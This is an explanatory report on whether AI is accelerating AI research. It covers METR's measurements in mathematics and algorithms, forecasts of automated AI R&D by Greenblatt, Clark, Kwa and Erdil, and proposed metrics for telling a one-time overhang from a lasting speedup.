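METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, but finds it harder to measure. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. One of the solutions disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial equations. Solutions to the Erdős problems, more than 1,100 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, have also become more frequent. But the rate had already risen in 2024, which METR can't explain, and the dates of the solutions are unreliable. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, progress has slowed and none of the solvers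 credited AI.

Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers across many fields contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that output per author had risen mostly because teams had grown.

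None of METR's seven series on algorithms shows a clear acceleration:

- **NanoGPT:** AI has contributed five records, a small share of the total gain. Progress picked up in late 2025, but people may have used AI without saying so.
- **CIFAR-10**, a contest to train an image classifier quickly: an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not unusual for the contest.
- **Stockfish**, the chess program: it has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one accepted change credits a language model.
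- **Gurobi**, a commercial optimisation program: it became 13% faster in 2022 but only 0.6% faster in 2025, and METR had no figure for 2026.
- **MIPLIB**, a library of optimisation problems: the biggest waves of better solutions came in 2019 and 2020.
- **The Hutter Prize** for compressing text: nobody has beaten the record since October 2023.
- **Matrix multiplication:** people proved every improvement in the theoretical limit, most recently in 2024.

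This is some evidence against the view that AI is already producing many new methods for AI research, because algorithms are the closest of the three fields to that work. METR's possible explanations are that people have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities, that models may be worse at optimisation, and that some of the data are poor. AI companies also have good reason to keep better training methods secret. Anthropic has limited how much Fable 5 will help customers develop frontier models, so outsiders can't use all of its capabilities.

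The few internal results that companies have announced are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. METR hoped to examine the possible explanations in a follow-up, but its list of research notes didn't include one by late November.

### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics shows more clearly how AI can go from collecting results to producing them. In October 2025 OpenAI said that a model had solved ten Erdős problems. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, soon pointed out that the model had only found solutions in the existing literature. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. This result was new, and Bloom helped verify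 it.

A new result can still come from old techniques. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel asked the mathematician how much we would learn if somebody applied every known technique to every open problem. Tao said nobody had the data to answer this. He said papers in the top journals usually tackle problems that can be solved about 80% of the way with existing methods, and the author has to invent something for the rest. He had seen AI become very good at applying existing methods but not at inventing new ones.

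By then AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems. Almost all of them had attracted very little previous work, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. After one busy month, AI stopped producing solutions without human help, although three groups had tried leading models on every problem in the collection. Tao estimated a success rate of 1% or 2% on any given problem. This was the pattern one would expect from an overhang. Tao thought a few more problems might be solved after the next big advance in models.

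Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That isn't directly comparable with Tao's figure, because the problems were different and OpenAI counted partial progress. But a better model had clearly made many more problems solvable. The solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came later that month.

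Progress in mathematics may therefore have come as a series of overhangs, each opened up by a better model. The series can continue even if each model eventually runs out of new ideas, but only while models keep improving. For AI research, the question is again whether each model helps enough to produce the next.

AI has still shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but Patel points out that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI can already produce "baby's first new theory", such as an interesting construction or a slightly different way of looking at a problem, and he expects it to progress from there.

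### How far the comparison carries over to AI research

In the same debate, Patel suggested that mathematics had a large overhang because no one person knew enough about several distant fields to connect them. He wondered whether AI research had one too. Greenblatt expected a smaller one, because fewer experts in machine learning have deep knowledge that others lack. He expected more from AI accumulating many small improvements.

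The history of the Transformer supports Patel's suggestion. Researchers knew about attention, its central mechanism, before the Transformer paper came out in 2017. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the design two years earlier. If so, a system good at connecting ideas might have found one of the largest gains in the field's history by combining existing work. But the right combination is much easier to spot in hindsight than when researchers still have to test the wrong ones.

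The speedrun supports Greenblatt's view. Since early 2025, contestants have cut the training time by 57% through many small changes, none worth more than 8%. Doubling the speed takes about 70 improvements of 1% each. But a new improvement can make earlier ones useless. In Prime Intellect's test, Kimi K3 removed two earlier improvements for this reason.

The comparison is weakest on cost. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that mathematicians had made no progress on for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this to mean $2,000 for each problem, and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many others it had tried without success. Even at $2,000 per problem, the search was cheap, and a computer could then check the proofs.

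Machine learning is more expensive even at small scale. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that beat the human record in May by cutting training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. They needed about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or about $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. In METR's test, experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, so even if the AI's thinking had been free, each gain would have cost only 10% to 30% less.

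This makes it harder to copy OpenAI's approach of trying thousands of problems and keeping the successes. With a 9% success rate, a company pays for about 11 attempts per success. If an attempt costs $200, a success costs about $2,200, but if each attempt needs a $1 million training run, a success costs about $11 million.

Better ideas would reduce that cost. The two contestants METR interviewed had set about a third of the speedrun's records, yet each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR's agents probably wasted much of their computing power, since they always had 32 chips available and ran experiments freely. An AI with a good contestant's judgement could get much further on the same budget, at least on small models, where each test is cheap.

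## What forecasters predict, and which measurements would test them

Published forecasts for automated AI research range from 2027 to 2040 and later. Much of that spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, so readers need to know how each forecaster defines the event before comparing the dates.

### What each date refers to

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 forecast for Redwood Research covers two milestones, parity and full automation. AI reaches parity when a leading AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020. It reaches full automation when losing all those people would slow the company by only about 5%. Suppose a company progresses at a pace of 100 with its staff and its current AI, 50 with its staff and 2020's AI, and 60 with its current AI alone. It has passed parity but not reached full automation, because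 losing its staff would still slow it by 40%.

Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. A summary of his post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, lists his chances of parity as 7% by the end of 2026 and 19% by the end of 2027. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from his earlier estimate of roughly 15%.

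In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. His criterion is easier to meet than the one behind the 26% forecast, because the system doesn't have to work as fast as a human staff or build as good a successor, and no company has to rely on it. Clark expects a first demonstration within a year or two, probably with a model well behind the frontier. Some of the gap between 60% and 26% therefore comes from the difference in definition, though probably not all of it.

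Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), forecasts a different milestone, 99% automation of AI R&D. At that point people still do the last 1% of the tasks and nothing can substitute for them, so a company that fired everyone would stop making progress. By Greenblatt's definition, that company would be far from full automation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
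|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor | Over 60% by end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by end of 2028 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Median 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
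| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Subtracting one median from another is also misleading. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats the top human experts in every important field of research comes about 3.5 years after his median for parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the second milestone only about 1.75 years later. Each step has some chance of taking very long, which pushes the later median back by more than the typical gap.

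Claims that AI progress has doubled or tripled in speed depend on the baseline pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup counts only if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas other definitions use 2018–2024 as the baseline. Because frontier progress sped up in 2024, doubling the later pace takes more progress than doubling the earlier one.

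Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but whether it will compound is disputed.

### What the forecasts assume

Kwa's model has eight parameters and makes its assumptions easy to see. It takes Charles Jones's equation for research, adds compute, and lets AI take over a share f of the tasks:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

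f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ are the weights on labour and compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. L is divided by 1 − f, the share of tasks AI has not taken over, because the same people concentrate on those tasks. The second equation shows how automation changes with effective compute, C × S. E is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks, and v is how fast automation rises as effective compute grows beyond E.

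Kwa guesses that AI did between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. If the share was 40% and v is one third, near the middle of his range for v, reaching 99% requires about 3.3 million times as much effective compute. In Kwa's model, software initially improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold a year. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach 99% in just under six years, in late 2031.

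The full model's median is 2032, close to this simple extension of the trend. Automation speeds up research in the model, but harder problems and slower growth in chips hold it back by a similar amount. With Kwa's weights, 99% automation makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as productive as it would be with the same people and chips and no automation, which falls short of an explosion. He deliberately left out superhuman research taste and the possibility of AI doing everything, either of which could make progress faster.

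An overhang would affect this forecast through the fivefold figure. If lasting research accounts for only threefold growth and a one-time gain supplied the rest, the same extension reaches 99% in a little over seven years, about a year and a half later than with fivefold growth. That is a modest delay for a forecast whose inputs are educated guesses. A much longer delay would require several things to go wrong together. In Kwa's scenario where AI progress stalls, compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, there are no new designs, and companies find nothing new to spend money on. He thinks even one or two more opportunities like the scaling of reinforcement learning could keep progress going.

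His model can already be checked against one later estimate. With the values above, AI would have been doing about half the tasks by July 2026, making researchers twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic that month was 2.5 times, which puts the company roughly half a year ahead of the model. But Anthropic may be ahead of other companies, and the 2.5 figure relies on the disputed value of the company's extra code.

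The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters and bases much of its forecast on time horizons, which makes it more exposed to an overhang. Kwa reports that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, can move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. If scaling up reinforcement learning made several doublings come quickly, a forecaster could mistake that for a trend that speeds itself up. Greenblatt sees real signs of such a trend in programming tasks that are easy to check, where an AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely. He had expected time horizons on those tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. He doubts this carries over to research taste, which he thinks is improving substantially more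 slowly.

When these versions of the two models were current, the AI Futures Model's fast scenarios reached superintelligence by about mid-2031. Eli Lifland has since given a median estimate of two years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, so the date of superintelligence depends heavily on when coding is automated.

The forecasters differ less on compute. Greenblatt expects its growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip factories reach their limits or investors hesitate. Kwa projects that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, then gradually more slowly. Both therefore treat the next few years as unusually favourable. If AI hasn't automated most research by the time compute growth slows, automating the rest will have to rely less on new chips.

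Clark argues in his forecast that AI can automate its own development without radical new ideas, because most progress comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again. He cites an Anthropic test in which models speed up the training of a small language model on ordinary processors. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. He also cites a test in which AI systems improve small open models after pretraining. The best system achieved about half the improvement that researchers at the companies that built the models had.

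These results support his claim about engineering. But each round of the routine he describes needs a bigger training run, so with a fixed stock of chips, AI progress would have to rely more on ideas. He accepts that AI can't yet produce radical ideas and that it would advance more slowly without them.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI is more hopeful about new ideas in pretraining. In a post on pretraining loss, he writes that "we could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental advances there, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027, but he gives no probability. The comparison assumes that the same approach will work in AI research, although experiments take far more resources than checking a proof.

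Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If an explosion would also bring full automation, he puts 20% on the next two years and only about 30% on the following eleven. Someone could hold both forecasts if they thought the feedback loop might take hold soon, while chips and easy gains are plentiful, but that bottlenecks would otherwise take a long time to clear. An overhang could raise the chance of an early explosion in this way, but it would not shorten the long wait if it ran out before the loop took hold.

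### Why forecasters read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process of automation differently. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the work and progress compounds. In another, AI takes over just as much, but each improvement yields too little to produce the next, and progress peters out. Some participants expected a few tasks to resist automation and limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law. Others expected progress to keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do, so research might go very fast while still depending on people.

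These forecasts predict much the same early results. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress would see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress would blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once the tools were fixed. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because the remaining tasks may be different in kind and harder.

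METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's summary. But Toner and colleagues had warned that when nobody has seen a bottleneck, it may not exist or may not have started to slow progress yet. In response to the assessment, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards, because that depends on how the loop behaves on a fixed stock of chips.

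*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which METR published in August 2025, reports a small survey that suggests what kind of evidence might lead people to agree. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction on other subjects, whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that growth in two years.

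The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Supposing that AI beat people at day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, since many participants already expected that by 2027. The superforecasters were apparently sceptical mainly about whether AI would get good at long projects. It is odd that the experts' median hardly moved, but with eight experts, individual forecasts could easily have changed a lot without moving it.

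The experts and superforecasters agreed about the pace but not about its consequences. The experts gave a median probability of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, including a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use in a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and the gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such events.

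The survey's main question also can't be used to distinguish an overhang from a lasting speedup. A large enough one-time gain spread over two years would satisfy it, whatever its cause. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up, and they expected the most acceleration in improvements made after pretraining, which is where the overhang in reinforcement learning was.

### Measuring software at a fixed amount of compute

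*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better tests, a set of 14 measurements that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. The most relevant is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this measurement doesn't show whether better algorithms, better data or bigger training runs caused the fall.

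Davidson would correct for scale by testing a company's newest methods with only last year's compute, which would rule out bigger training runs as the cause of any improvement. He wants companies to publish the result so that outsiders can judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

Repeating the test every six months would show how long a speedup lasts. Suppose software normally becomes twice as efficient in each half-year. An overhang worth an extra factor of four and a lasting doubling of the pace might look like this:

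| Half-year | One-time gain | Lasting speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the change) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 4 times |

An observer can't distinguish the two in the first year after the change, but can with the fourth measurement. Even then, a company might have kept up the pace by buying more chips for experiments, so it would also have to publish its experiment compute.

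Pretraining loss could be reported in the same way, for models trained with equal compute. OpenAI has published loss only by date, and Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help to interpret it. Still, the existing record allows a rough test. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's loss would fall that far in about five or six months at the pace METR measured for 2026, compared with about three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

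If clearing a backlog caused the steep fall, OpenAI's progress should soon slow, and it should not reach that range until near the end of the decade. If AI labour now sustains the fall, OpenAI should reach it in 2027. A much larger training run could also get OpenAI there, so loss at equal compute would be much more informative. Because loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a company would also need to test its finished models at fixed compute.

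### Measuring how companies use AI

Chan and colleagues list several other measurements of how far a company has automated its research. They suggest reporting how much compute goes to AI agents working inside the company, compared with AI serving customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. They also suggest reporting spending on compute as a share of all research spending, which should rise as AI replaces paid labour. But this share would also rise if the company paid for a larger training run or chips became more expensive, so it is weak evidence by itself.

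Software could record how researchers divide their day between doing the work themselves and directing or checking AI. The number of researchers is a less useful measure because it could stay high or even grow until shortly before full automation, as people become more valuable when they do the few tasks that limit the pace of everything else.

Toner and colleagues add a more direct measure of research taste, which is the share of experiment compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI. Companies have little reason to use scarce chips on ideas they don't trust. They also propose tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them, and then to setting a research strategy, although they knew of no tests for the last two.

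No company has to publish most of this, but the two explanations do make different predictions:

| Measurement | If the gain is one-time | If the speedup lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency at fixed training compute | Jumps, then returns to its old rate of growth | Keeps growing at the faster rate |
| Pretraining loss at fixed compute | Falls steeply while a backlog lasts, then slowly | Keeps falling steeply over several generations of models |
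| Compute for AI agents inside the company | Levels off as known improvements run out | Keeps growing, and extra agents keep producing gains |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises while the company takes up spare chips, then levels off | Keeps rising as AI replaces paid labour |
| Researchers' time | Moves towards directing AI only while there is a backlog to clear | Moves towards directing AI and stays there |
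| Experiments designed mainly by AI | Mostly apply known methods, with shrinking gains | Take a growing share of compute and find new methods |

The first two rows measure results, so they should count for most. The others measure activity, and a company could automate nearly all its research while its progress slowed. Chan and colleagues also point out the opposite danger, that a company held up by a single human task may report a lot of automation and little acceleration, then speed up dramatically after a small further change. Most of these measurements also describe automation that has already happened, so they may give little warning.

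Companies are reluctant to publish the most useful figures because competitors could learn from them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

Industry totals would protect companies' secrets, but they could hide whether each company sped up once or repeatedly. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic each got one speedup from reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If a third company had followed a year later, the industry's average would have kept accelerating for three years, even though no company had sped up more than once. To detect this, a government would need separate figures for each company, with dates and training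 compute.
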